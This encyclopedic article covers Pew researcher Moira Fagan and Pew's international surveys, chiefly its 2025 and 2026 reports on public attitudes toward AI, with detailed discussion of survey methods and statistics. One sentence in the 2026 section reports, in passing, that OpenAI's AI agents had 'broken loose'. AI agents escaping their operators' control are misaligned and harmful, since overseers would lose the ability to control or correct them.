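# Moira Fagan and Pew Research Center's International Surveys on AI

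## Fagan's career and role at Pew Research Center

Moira Fagan is a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation that conducts and publishes opinion polls. She belongs to its global attitudes team, which surveys adults in dozens of countries, and she co-authored Pew's two large international reports on public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI). The first, covering 25 countries, came out in October 2025, and the second, covering 37, in September 2026. Her Pew staff page lists her field as international survey research and gives perceptions of international organisations and views of global threats, but not AI, as examples of what she writes about. The page also lists a B.A. from the University of Puget Sound and an M.A. in international affairs from American University.

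Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US charity and its main funder. It calls itself a "fact tank" and studies politics, religion, migration, news habits and technology, among other subjects, mostly in the United States. The global attitudes team studies public opinion abroad and American opinion of the rest of the world. Richard Wike directs it, with Jacob Poushter and Laura Silver as associate directors. The team's main survey is the Global Attitudes Survey, which polls adults in many countries each year and which Pew names by season and year ("Spring 2025").

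Authorship varies among the team's reports. In June 2026, Fagan and three colleagues wrote *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver et al., 2026), which covered the image of the United States. She was not an author of the July report on opinion of China, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver et al., 2026). Silver, Wike, Fagan and Jordan Lippert wrote the September report on AI, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026).

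### Job titles

Pew's staff page gives no dates, so this account of Fagan's career relies on the staff lists at the back of Pew's reports and a few web records. Pew created her online staff record on September 19, 2018, but she was probably working there earlier. The World Economic Forum's author page for Fagan describes her as a research assistant at Pew and lists two articles. One of them, about how people in NATO countries see the alliance, was timed to a July NATO meeting in Brussels, probably the summit held there in July 2018.

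Pew Research Center's *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation* also lists Fagan as a research assistant in its acknowledgments. A later Pew Research Center list gives her title as research analyst and places her second of the three lead names. Neither list is dated, but a colleague's promotion shows their order, since Poushter is a senior researcher in the first and an associate director in the second.

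Fagan next became a research associate and held that title for some time. It appears in the staff record that Pew last modified in April 2024, in the acknowledgments of Pew's 2025 report on global threats, and in the first of the AI reports, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), from October of that year. Pew did not yet list Fagan as a senior researcher in the acknowledgments of its report on the US image, dated June 23, 2026, but did so in the *Acknowledgments* (2026) of a report on American views of other countries' culture and politics, dated December 7, 2026. The promotion therefore seems to fall in the second half of 2026. Copies of Pew's staff directory, *Our Leadership & Staff*, still show the older title, so the current staff page is the better guide.

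### From a question to an interview

Pew describes Fagan as involved in every stage of the research: designing questionnaires, controlling data quality during collection, and analysing the results. It does not publish who did which part of a given survey, but the stages are documented well enough to follow a round of the Global Attitudes Survey from beginning to end.

It begins with choosing topics and drafting questions. Poushter's duties include both, according to Aspen Institute CE's profile *Jacob Poushter*. Drafting can take years. *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global 'Superpowers'* (Lippert, Clancy and Silver, 2026) describes how three of Fagan's colleagues tried to write one new question for the survey. Pew had long asked people to pick the world's leading economic or military power from a fixed list, so they could not answer "several" or "none". In winter 2024 the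 team tested a replacement on 12 US adults in cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer asks the question and then asks how the person understood it. The draft asked whether the world was "unipolar", "bipolar" or "multipolar". Those words confused some people. Others could name the superpowers more easily than count them, and a couple thought the question was about supernatural abilities.

So the team rewrote the question to ask which country or countries are superpowers, defining a superpower as a country that is both militarily and economically dominant. In March 2026 they ran two forms of it on a US survey. One group of respondents went straight to the question, with "none" and "don't know" as options. The other group first had to say whether any country was a superpower, and only those who said yes went on to name one. Both groups named the United States most often, then China, then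 Russia. But the group that got the preliminary question was more likely to express uncertainty, with 23% not sure at the first step and another 5% at the second. An extra question can therefore change how much doubt a survey records, which matters for subjects that many respondents have barely thought about.

Pew uses outside firms to conduct its interviews abroad. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and Social Research Centre directed the fieldwork in spring 2025, and Pew Research Center's methodology for the Spring 2026 survey lists the same three. The 2025 AI report draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States between January 8 and April 26, an average of a little under 1,200 per country. Interviewers spoke to people by phone in 13 countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada, and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya, Brazil and Turkey. Australians answered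 through a panel that combines online interviews with another mode.

Mixing survey modes is a compromise because people may answer an in-person interviewer differently than they answer questions on a screen, and this could explain part of a gap between two countries. Comparisons over time have the same weakness because Pew has changed the mode in several countries, as it notes in its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) for the June report.

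Pew also adapts some questions to local contexts. In most countries it asks people to place themselves on a scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right", but in Japan and South Korea the scale runs from progressive to conservative. Pew did not ask this question in India, Indonesia or Kenya in 2025. "More education" means at least upper secondary school in middle-income countries and education beyond upper secondary school in high-income countries.

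All of these respondents are people, which can no longer be assumed in opinion research in 2026. Claudia Deane, Pew's executive vice president, wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026) that Pew does not use AI to create or model "synthetic public opinion".

### The American Trends Panel

The US figures in the international reports come from a different source, the American Trends Panel, whose members are US adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. To recruit them, Pew draws a random sample of home addresses from a US Postal Service file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails a letter with a small payment to each. It invites the adult in each household with the next birthday, and people cannot volunteer. Most members answer online and a few by telephone with a live interviewer, in English or Spanish. Pew pays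 them $5 to $20 a survey.

Each survey of the panel is a "wave". The 2025 AI report used two, and Pew Research Center's methodology for that report describes both:

| | Wave 166 | Wave 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | March 24–30 | June 9–15 |
| AI questions | Trust in various regulators | Awareness, concern and excitement |
| Respondents, out of those sampled | 3,605 of 4,045 (89%) | 5,023 of 5,737 (88%) |
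| Cumulative response rate | 3% | 3% |
| Margin of sampling error | ±1.9 points | ±1.6 points |

Pew put the two sets of questions to separate samples of Americans, so it could not check whether those who were excited about AI also trusted their government to regulate it. It left the United States out of that part of the analysis.

The two response rates in the table differ because they cover different groups. The higher rate is based only on panel members whom Pew invited to that wave. The lower rate also includes everyone who ignored the original letter or has since dropped out, and it gives more reason for caution.

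Pew's researchers then check the quality of the data by looking for "satisficing", which means getting through a survey with as little effort as possible, for example by leaving many questions blank or always choosing the first answer. They removed three respondents from each wave for satisficing.

Pew then weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the country. Suppose graduates are a third of all adults but half of the respondents. Each graduate would get a weight of two-thirds and everyone else a weight of four-thirds. Pew does this for many traits at once, including gender, race, education and party. It starts from each member's chance of having entered the panel, adjusts the whole panel to match population figures, adjusts again for those who completed the wave, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people cannot swing a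 result. It also scales back groups it oversampled, such as Jewish and Muslim adults in Wave 166.

Weighting can only correct imbalances in the traits used to calculate the weights. If people who join survey panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, weighting will not fully remove the difference, and the margin of error will not account for it. Pew warns in its methodology that question wording and practical difficulties can also introduce error or bias.

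### Medians across countries

Pew summarizes results from many countries with the median, the middle percentage when the countries are ranked from lowest to highest. If the shares of adults worried about something in five hypothetical countries were 20%, 30%, 35%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 35% and the average 45%. If the highest share were 95% instead, the average would rise but the median would still be 35%.

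A median also ignores population. Suppose the last of the five countries has a billion adults and the other four have ten million each. About 78% of all adults in the five countries are then worried, but the median is still 35%. A median of 35% across five countries therefore describes a typical country and does not mean that 35% of people are worried. The same is true of every median in Fagan's AI reports, where India counts as much as Greece.

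### Publication, bylines and policy positions

A finished report has a main text, a methodology and a topline, which lists the exact wording of each question and the percentage of people in each country who gave each answer. Small discrepancies in the topline are usually due to rounding. Since 2024, Pew has added up the unrounded figures, so if 34.4% trust a government somewhat and 20.4% trust it a lot, it prints 34% and 20% but a combined 55%.

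Pew reports list their authors in the byline and everyone who contributed in the acknowledgments. The October 2025 AI report lists three authors, with Fagan second, and 28 other contributors, including methodologists and a graphics designer. The December 2026 report lists Fagan only in the acknowledgments. Her name in a byline is therefore good evidence that she helped write the report, but weak evidence that she wrote any particular question or sentence in it.

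Pew calls itself "nonadvocacy", which Wike (2026) explained in a set of slides, *American Public Opinion on Foreign Policy*, as "we do not take policy positions or make recommendations". Fagan's work there is therefore no evidence of what she would like governments to do. When a report with her name on it finds that most people in some country distrust China to regulate AI, she and her co-authors are not arguing that China should be kept from doing so, or that the public is right. The work still involves judgement. Somebody at Pew decided to ask in 2025 about trust in governments and the European Union as regulators of AI, and to offer "concerned", "excited" and "equally both" as the possible feelings about AI, and different choices would have produced a different report.

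Searches of the web and the news for Fagan's name found no interview or personal statement giving her own opinion of AI, though they may have missed a podcast or a recorded talk. Some of her colleagues are more visible. Wike has written for *Politico*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, among others, and numerous news organisations have interviewed him, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Wike*.

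## Reports on democracy, free speech and the image of the United States

Fagan's early publications at Pew were short pieces on NATO and global threats. One, which the World Economic Forum republished, reported that people were as concerned about climate change as about infectious disease. Fagan and Poushter found in *NATO Seen Favorably Across Member States* (2020) that a median of 53% of adults in 16 member countries had a favourable view of the alliance. But a median of only 38% thought their own country should defend an ally against a Russian attack, while 60% expected the United States to do so. In Italy the figures were 25% and 75%.

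Pew repeats such questions for years so its researchers can compare the answers. In 2019, 61% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had a favourable view of NATO. By 2026 the figures were 75% and 42%, according to Euronews' *How do citizens of NATO countries view the alliance* (2026), so the gap had grown from 16 points to 33. Part of the increase may come from Pew's switch from phone to mostly online interviews in the United States.

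Pew has also long asked about the United Nations. Pew Research Center's *United Nations gets mostly positive marks from people around the world* reported a median of 61% favourable across 32 countries in 2019, and Fagan and Armeli (2026) reported 55% in *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably*. These medians do not show a six-point fall, because the two sets of countries differ. Changes within countries where Pew asked more than once are better evidence. Since Pew last asked, favourable views had fallen in ten countries, including a drop from 80% to 63% in Nigeria within a year, and had risen only in Sri Lanka. Fagan and Armeli also compared answers by age and ideology. In Italy, adults under 35 were 23 points more favourable than those aged 50 and over, and in the United States 76% of liberals viewed the UN favourably, compared with 35% of conservatives.

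Four longer reports with Fagan in the byline apply these methods to other subjects.

### Closeness to people abroad

*Attitudes on an Interconnected World* (2023), by Richard Wike, Janell Fetterolf, Fagan and Sneha Gubbala, reports how close 30,861 adults in 24 countries felt to other people and how involved they thought their country should be in world affairs. The interviews took place between February and May 2023. A median of 83% felt close to people in their own country and 78% to people in their local community, but only 50% felt close to people all over the world. That last share ranged from 79% in Italy to 22% in Indonesia. It was 35% in the United States, where people were also the least likely to feel close to others in their own country (66%).

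Asked to choose between two statements about world affairs, a median of 55% said their country should pay less attention to problems abroad and concentrate on those at home, while 43% said it was best to be active in the world. The share of Americans who favoured an active role fell from 53% in 2019 to 43% in 2023. It barely changed among liberals (67% to 65%) but fell from 42% to 30% among conservatives. In many other countries, people on the left were also more likely than those on the right to favour an active role, though the reverse was true in South Korea and Argentina.

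The 55% is a poor measure of indifference to foreigners, because neither statement shows why a person chose it. In 2022 Pew held 16 focus groups with young adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and those who wanted their country to focus on problems at home had different reasons. Some on the left felt a moral duty to help other countries but were sceptical of their government and thought their own country needed dramatic change first. Those on the right thought their country could not spare the resources.

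People who had travelled more also tended to feel closer to others around the world. This does not show that travel caused the closeness, because people with more money and education travel more, and people already interested in other countries may do so too. The threshold for "high" travel experience also had to vary by country. It was at least ten foreign countries for a Swede, five for an American and one for a Kenyan, so the measure works for comparing Kenyans with each other but not with Swedes.

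### An open question about democracy

In *What Can Improve Democracy?* (2024), Laura Silver, Fagan, Christine Huang and Laura Clancy analysed answers to an open question from the same 2023 survey, in which people said in their own words what would help democracy work better in their country. An open question lets people raise things the researchers had not thought of, but somebody then has to turn thousands of answers into percentages.

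The appendix to Pew Research Center's *What Can Improve Democracy?* explains how the team sorted the answers by theme. Researchers read random samples of the answers, some in translation, and noted recurring ideas. They grouped these into a codebook, a list of themes with rules for applying each. Several people then separately applied it to the same batch of at least 75 English answers, discussed their disagreements, and revised the rules. They repeated this process five times. Before assigning themes, coders decided whether each response answered the question and set aside those that amounted to "I don't know".

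The team measured agreement between coders with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. One answer could fall under several themes, so Pew used a version that gives credit for partial overlap. If one coder marked an answer "politicians" and another marked it "politicians" and "special interests", they partly agreed. The alpha for the codebook was 0.70, so the coders disagreed 30% as much as chance would predict. That is acceptable, though many individual answers could still be coded differently.

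Pew then used 0.70 as the pass mark for the people who coded the full set of 25,005 answers in 36 languages. Professional translators coded most of the non-English answers in the original language. For rare languages, they translated the answers into English for Pew's staff to code. The staff also coded the Spanish and Japanese answers. The researchers then merged the 25 original codes into 17 themes, plus one for people who gave no answer.

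The most common theme in almost every country was a desire for more representative, competent or responsive politicians. In the United States, reform of the government system tied for first, and term limits were an especially popular idea. Some respondents wanted what people elsewhere wanted to abolish. For example, a Canadian called for compulsory voting, while an Australian wanted their country to end it.

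The percentages are harder to compare than those from a question with fixed options. The share of people who gave no answer was 4% in Spain and 47% in the United States, so no theme in the United States could have exceeded 53%. Average answer length also varied, from 32 words in Spain to nine in Argentina, and longer answers can cover more themes. The authors therefore give each theme's rank as well as its percentage. In Poland only 10% mentioned politicians, but the theme ranked second, while in South Africa 18% did and it ranked third. People who did not mention a theme such as term limits may still favour them.

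### How free people feel

*Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025), by Jacob Poushter, Maria Smerkovich, Fagan and Andrew Prozorovsky, returned to fixed answer options. It covers 35 countries and draws on interviews with 40,494 adults outside the United States between January and May 2024, and on US surveys from 2024 and early 2025. People rated how important it was to have free speech, a free press and a free internet without government censorship, and then how free each of these was in their country.

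A median of 59% called free speech very important, but only 31% thought people in their country were completely free to say what they wanted. For press freedom, the figures were 61% and 28%. For internet freedom, they were much closer, at 55% and 50%.

The authors call the difference a "freedom gap". They calculated it for each country using broader categories, comparing the share of people who called a freedom at least somewhat important with the share who thought it was at least somewhat present. They found a significant difference on free speech in 31 countries. In 30 of these, more people valued free speech than thought they had it, and the gap was widest in Turkey, at 91% against 52%. The exception was India, where slightly more people thought they had free speech than called it important. For freedom on the internet, this reverse gap appeared in 17 countries.

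A freedom gap compares two national totals and does not count the individuals who want a freedom they lack. In a country where half the people value free speech but do not feel free to speak, and the other half feel free but do not value it, the gap would be zero.

These answers also do not measure censorship itself. In Turkey, 40% of those who supported President Erdoğan's government said the media were completely free, compared with 7% of other Turks, who live under the same laws. The American figures show this more clearly because Pew asked in April 2024, under President Biden, and again in early 2025, under President Trump. Both times, 33% of Americans called their press completely free, but the share rose from 29% to 42% among Republicans and fell from 38% to 25% among Democrats.

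The trend figures are more reliable than those on the UN because Poushter and colleagues calculated them from the same 22 countries each time. The median share of people who called a free press very important rose from 56% in 2015 to 62% in 2024. In Turkey, the share rose from 45% to 71%.

### The United States in 2026

In June 2026, Wike, Silver, Fagan and Jonathan Schulman published a report on the image of the United States, based on interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 other countries between February 8 and May 13, 2026. A median of 23% had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, below Xi Jinping of China (34%) and Vladimir Putin of Russia (31%). A median of 37% had a favourable view of the United States, and 57% had an unfavourable one.

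Confidence in Trump varied widely within some countries. In Nigeria 65% had confidence in him, one of the highest shares in any country surveyed, but the share was 87% among Christians and 33% among Muslims. The gap had grown much wider over the previous year, as confidence rose by 6 points among Christians and fell by 41 among Muslims. People on the right were more confident in Trump in 18 of the 27 countries where Pew measured ideology. But among Italians who liked the right-wing Brothers of Italy party, confidence fell from 49% to 30% in a year.

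The steepest falls came on whether the United States was a reliable partner. In Canada the share who thought so dropped from 83% in 2022 to 35%. Pew had also asked this question in 2021, and the earlier figures change the picture:

| % calling the US a reliable partner | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 |
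| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| Hungary | not asked | 59 | 65 |

In several countries 2022 was a high point. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and Pew Research Center titled that year's report *International Attitudes Toward the U.S., NATO and Russia in a Time of Crisis*. Measured from 2021 instead, the Canadian fall is still 33 points, down from 48, but the South Korean fall almost disappears. 2022 is a natural baseline because Pew last asked the question then, but it makes the decline look larger in some countries than a longer comparison would.

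### Testing the effect of the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, when fieldwork had begun in only a few countries, the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. A median of 74% across the 36 countries disapproved of how Trump was dealing with Iran. Disapproval of a policy doesn't show that it changed anyone's view of the United States, so Pew's researchers looked for shifts in opinion during the fieldwork. They published that analysis separately as *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026). It appears on the Pew staff page of David Tully, a senior researcher on the team, but it is unclear whether it is Fagan's work.

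The obvious approach, comparing people interviewed in different weeks, is imprecise because most countries have only about 1,000 respondents. If the interviews were spread evenly over five weeks, each week would have about 200 people, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points on each week's figure and 10 points on the difference between two weeks. A real fall of 8 points could easily go undetected. The weekly groups may also differ in other ways, because face-to-face interviewers move from one area to another and some people only answer the phone on the third try.

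The team therefore used regression, a technique that estimates how one thing varies with several others at once. In simplified form:

chance of a favourable view = a + b × (date of interview) + adjustments for age, gender, education and ideology

*a* is the starting level and *b* is the change in that chance with each passing day. If *b* is clearly below zero, people interviewed later were less favourable. The estimate uses the whole sample, so it is more precise than a comparison of two weeks. The adjustments account for changes in who was answering. For example, if older people liked the United States more and interviewers reached them first, favourability would fall over the weeks even if nobody had changed their mind. Adjusting for age would remove that false decline.

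After these adjustments, views of the United States still fell significantly in Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant changes, up or down, in 36 countries, so eight falls are unlikely to be a fluke. Views of the national economy also worsened in about a third of the countries, including South Korea, which relies on energy shipped through the Strait of Hormuz and had a sharp rise in energy prices.

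Views of the United States did not change significantly in Spain or Germany, where they were already very negative. Results are harder to interpret in nearly all the Muslim-majority places, because Pew waited until after Ramadan to start interviews and opinion may already have moved by then. In Pakistan, views improved slightly. Interviews there began on April 8, days before the country hosted peace talks between the United States and Iran.

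Pew Research Center concludes that its surveys captured "a genuine shift", which is reasonable for the eight countries together but less secure for any one of them. Pew did not ask about ideology in India, Kenya or Sri Lanka, so it could not adjust for ideology there. It also does not list region among its adjustments, although it says interviewers' movements around a country could cause error. Because the regression relies on interview dates, it can show that opinion fell during the war but cannot separate the war's effect from that of other events in the same weeks, including news about tariffs and domestic politics.

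## The 2025 survey of views on AI in 25 countries

On October 15, 2025, Pew published *How People Around the World View AI*. It does not appear to have explained publicly why it chose Poushter, Fagan and their colleague Manolo Corichi to write the report. The most likely explanation is that the choice was routine, since the AI questions were part of the Global Attitudes Survey and someone on Fagan's team had to write up the answers. Two months earlier, Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025) had reported other answers from the same round of interviews in *International Opinion on Global Threats*.

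Pew Research Center credited Fagan as a research assistant on its September 2018 report about job automation, by Richard Wike and Bruce Stokes. The report used a survey of 9,670 adults in nine countries, plus older American data. The share of adults who thought robots and computers would probably or definitely do much of humans' work within 50 years ranged from 65% in the United States to 91% in Greece. In each of the nine countries, at least 74% thought ordinary people would then have a hard time finding jobs, and none had a majority that expected new, better-paying jobs.

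In *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* (January 2025), Wike, Fagan and colleagues asked people in 36 countries how much each of six factors contributed to inequality, including robots and computers doing work that humans used to do. A median of 31% thought this automation contributed a great deal, compared with 60% for the political influence of the rich. In France, 47% of people who placed themselves in the working or lower class thought automation contributed a great deal, as did 24% of those who placed themselves in the upper classes.

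Neither survey asked about AI by name. Pew's science team had done so in 20 places between October 2019 and March 2020. Courtney Johnson and Alec Tyson, not Fagan, reported in Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) that a median of 53% thought AI had been good for society and 33% thought it had been bad. Comparing those figures with the 2025 results doesn't show that opinion had soured, because the 2025 survey covered different places and asked a different question. Someone can think AI has been good for society so far and still worry about having more of it in daily life.

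### Design and wording

The report combines Pew's 28,333 interviews in 24 countries outside the United States with two separate samples of American adults. Pew asked 3,605 Americans about trust in March and asked 5,023 the remaining questions in June. Analyses that link answers about trust to other answers therefore leave out the United States.

Pew first defined AI for respondents as technology that learns to do things people usually do, such as recognizing images or speech. It then asked whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it. Next, it asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Finally, it asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. The options were a lot, some, not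 too much, none at all and not sure.

The definition was modest for 2025, with no mention of chatbots or of programs that carry out tasks on their own. People who followed the news presumably had ChatGPT in mind anyway, but the many who had never heard of AI had little but the definition to go on. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer when Pew asked how it made them feel. The topline shows no filter on that question, so everyone seems to have been asked it. Even if all the people who gave no answer came from the 49%, nearly four in ten Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing about AI and then described how it made them feel. The figures for Indonesia (43% and 5%) give a similar result. Such answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology more than any view of AI.

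### Main results

Poushter and colleagues reported these percentages:

| % of adults who … | Median | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| had heard or read a lot about AI | 34 | Japan, 53 | Kenya, 12 |
| were more concerned than excited | 34 | US and Italy, 50 | South Korea, 16 |
| were equally concerned and excited | 42 | South Korea, 61 | Israel, 34 |
| were more excited than concerned | 16 | Israel, 29 | Canada, 9 |
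| trusted their own country to regulate AI | 55 | India, 89 | Greece, 22 |
| trusted the EU | 53 | Nigeria, 72 | Brazil, 26 |
| trusted the US | 37 | Nigeria, 79 | France, 21 |
| trusted China | 27 | Nigeria, 79 | Japan, 7 |

"Trusted" combines the answers "a lot" and "some". The three medians for feelings add up to 92% because some people gave no answer and each median can come from a different country.

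People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI. The correlation between a country's GDP per capita and the share of its adults who had heard a lot was 0.81, which means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between countries (0.81² ≈ 0.66). In the United States, where GDP per capita is about $86,000, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya, where it is $2,200. South Korea is an exception, a rich country where only 21% had heard a lot, about the same as in Brazil. Age explains some of this, since the share was 52% among South Koreans under 35 and 6% among those aged 50 and over.

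Countries with similar awareness of AI sometimes differed widely in their concern about it. Americans and Japanese were about equally aware of AI, but 50% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 28% of Japanese. Few people in either Brazil or India had heard a lot about AI, yet 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, compared with 19% of Indians.

Nine of the 25 countries are EU members, so their citizens were partly rating themselves when asked whether they trusted the EU to regulate AI. In the 15 countries that are neither EU members nor the United States, the EU still led the United States, with medians of 53% and 41% in the topline figures. But eight of those 15 countries, including India, Israel and Nigeria, trusted the United States more. Some of the differences were only a few points.

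### Age, party and trust

In most countries, older adults were more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned. The gap was largest in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States it was only 7 points (54% and 47%). *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the chapter on this question, also reports differences by gender and internet use. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. In Greece, 20% of people online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

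In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This could mean that learning about AI makes people like it, or that people who like it read about it more. Age could also explain the pattern, since young people tend to be better informed and more excited.

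Party mattered more for trust in AI regulation. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Pew asked the question two months into President Trump's second term, and supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most other countries. Trust in the United States and the EU to regulate AI also varied with politics elsewhere. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view.

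Probably few of these people had compared American and European AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. In India, only 46% of adults had heard even a little about AI, but 89% trusted their country to regulate it, so at least four in ten trusted it to regulate something they had not heard of or could not say whether they had. The question seems to measure opinion of a government or institution at least as much as opinion of its AI policy.

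Distrust is also hard to interpret because Pew did not ask how strict regulation should be. A person who expects a government to be too weak to restrain AI companies and a person who expects it to regulate them too heavily could both answer "no trust at all".

### Whether the headline fits

The report's subtitle begins "More are concerned than excited about its use". People who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited in 23 of the 25 countries, all except Israel and South Korea. The subtitle doesn't mention people who were equally concerned and excited, who Pew found were the largest group in 15 countries.

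The printed percentages actually put that group first in 18 countries. Pew does not explain the difference, but it may have counted only leads too large to be sampling error. If two answers to the same question have shares p and q in a sample of n people, the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) ÷ n)

In Poland, 42% were equally concerned and excited and 37% were mainly concerned. With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for this 5-point lead is 5.5 points. Weighting widens the margin, so the leads in Israel (5 points) and Argentina (2 points) are probably also smaller than their margins of error. The next narrowest lead is 7 points, in the United Kingdom. Without Poland, Israel and Argentina, the count would be 15 countries.

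"Equally" is also a vague answer, since it suits both someone who is thrilled and terrified and someone who hardly cares. When it is added to each side in turn, the topline figures give a median of 81% who were at least as concerned as excited, and a median of 59% who were at least as excited as concerned. Pew could have written a positive headline about the 59%, but the larger figure supports its choice to stress concern. Neither figure measures how strongly anyone felt.

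### People who gave no answer

In India 26% of respondents gave no answer to the concerned-or-excited question. The shares were also high in Turkey and Nigeria (20% each) and Israel (16%). Pew includes these people when it calculates its percentages, which lowers every other figure. To find the share among those who did answer, divide by the proportion who answered:

19% ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 26%

About a quarter of Indians who gave an answer were mainly concerned, compared with about a fifth of all Indians surveyed. This correction moves India from just above South Korea to just above Israel, still near the bottom of the ranking. It assumes that people who gave no answer would have divided the same way as those who did. If none of them were mainly concerned, the true figure would be 19%, and if all of them were, it would be 45%.

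Applying the same correction to all 25 countries leaves the median at 34%, because in most of them no more than 6% of respondents failed to answer. The missing answers therefore mainly affect comparisons between particular countries. At least 5% gave no answer in every country where Pew interviewed face to face. Among the countries surveyed by phone, only Poland reached that level. The interview method may be part of the reason, but awareness of AI was also low in most of the face-to-face countries.

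Missing answers also affect some of the age gaps. In ten countries, adults aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to answer. This lowers the percentage of older adults recorded as concerned, so the gap among people with an opinion is probably a little larger than the published one.

### What the survey left out

None of the published questions asked what people were concerned about. Respondents who chose "more concerned than excited" might have been thinking of jobs, faked videos, children's homework, or AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The results therefore don't show how many people share the worries of AI safety researchers. Pew says it may release more questions from the survey later.

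The survey also does not show how worry about AI ranks against other worries. Pew Research Center's August report on global threats used the same interviews abroad, but they covered only five threats: false information online, the global economy, terrorism, climate change and infectious disease. False information ranked first, with a median of 72% calling it a major threat. Some of those people may have been thinking of AI-generated text and images, but the question did not mention AI.

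Pew did not survey China, so the 27% median for trust in China to regulate AI comes entirely from people in other countries, while the American and EU figures include responses from some of their own citizens. The survey also doesn't show how many Chinese adults trust their own government to regulate AI or how they feel about AI's spread.

### Press coverage

News reports mostly repeated the medians correctly, but several claimed more than the medians showed. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* put the United States first, although its own text noted that Italy had the same figure, 50%. Australia (49%) and Brazil (48%) were too close to separate from either. The article also said the 28,333 interviews were conducted by phone in 25 countries, but they took place in 24 countries, all outside the United States, and Pew interviewed people in person in ten of them.

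Tangermann wrote in *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that much of the world was "growing deeply concerned". Pew had asked about concern, which is milder than fear, and its report has no earlier figures to show whether concern had grown.

Other outlets led with regulation. Whitford (2025), in *EU leads in trust as regulator amid global AI concern, Pew says*, called the report the first of its kind. That is reasonable if it means a full Pew report on global views of AI, though Johnson and Tyson had written up an international question five years earlier. In *AI anxiety*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, Combs ranked countries by their concern about "labour disruption" and other issues, although Pew had not asked about jobs. Combs also listed Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that trusted China more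 than the United States to regulate AI, but the two were level at 79% in Nigeria, and the United States was a point ahead in Kenya. Axios, Combs and Tangermann all credited the findings to Pew and named none of the three authors.

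## The 2026 survey of views on AI in 37 countries

On September 17, 2026, Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Fagan and Lippert published *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. The report covers 37 countries and adds questions on employment and the gap between rich and poor. "Growth" in the title means growth in the number of jobs. Only Fagan has a byline on both this report and the 2025 one.

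The report has chapters on awareness of AI, on young people, on high-income countries and on trust in China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI. It compares high-income with middle-income countries, using the World Bank's classification.

### Sample and dates

News reports give different sizes for the survey. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444, put it at more than 42,000 people, interviewed between early February and mid-May. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) put it at more than 50,000, interviewed between February and June. Both are probably right, because the smaller figure appears to leave out Americans, whom Pew surveyed separately in late June. Horváth's figure and dates match the 42,151 interviews outside the United States that Pew used for its June report on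 the image of the United States. Adding about 7,850 Americans would bring the total to 50,000, which is plausible because Pew's two American samples in 2025 totaled 8,628.

By the time the report came out, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had backed a slowdown in a speech the week before. Horváth points out that the interviews also came before news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken loose, after which worry about AI became more prominent. Concern may well have been higher by September than the survey found.

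### Jobs and inequality

The American version of the new question asks whether AI will lead to fewer jobs, more jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years, and people can also say they are not sure. In Australia and South Korea, 76% expected fewer jobs. The United States came third, at 71%, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In Hungary, which was in the middle of the ranking, 50% expected fewer jobs, 17% little change and 6% more jobs.

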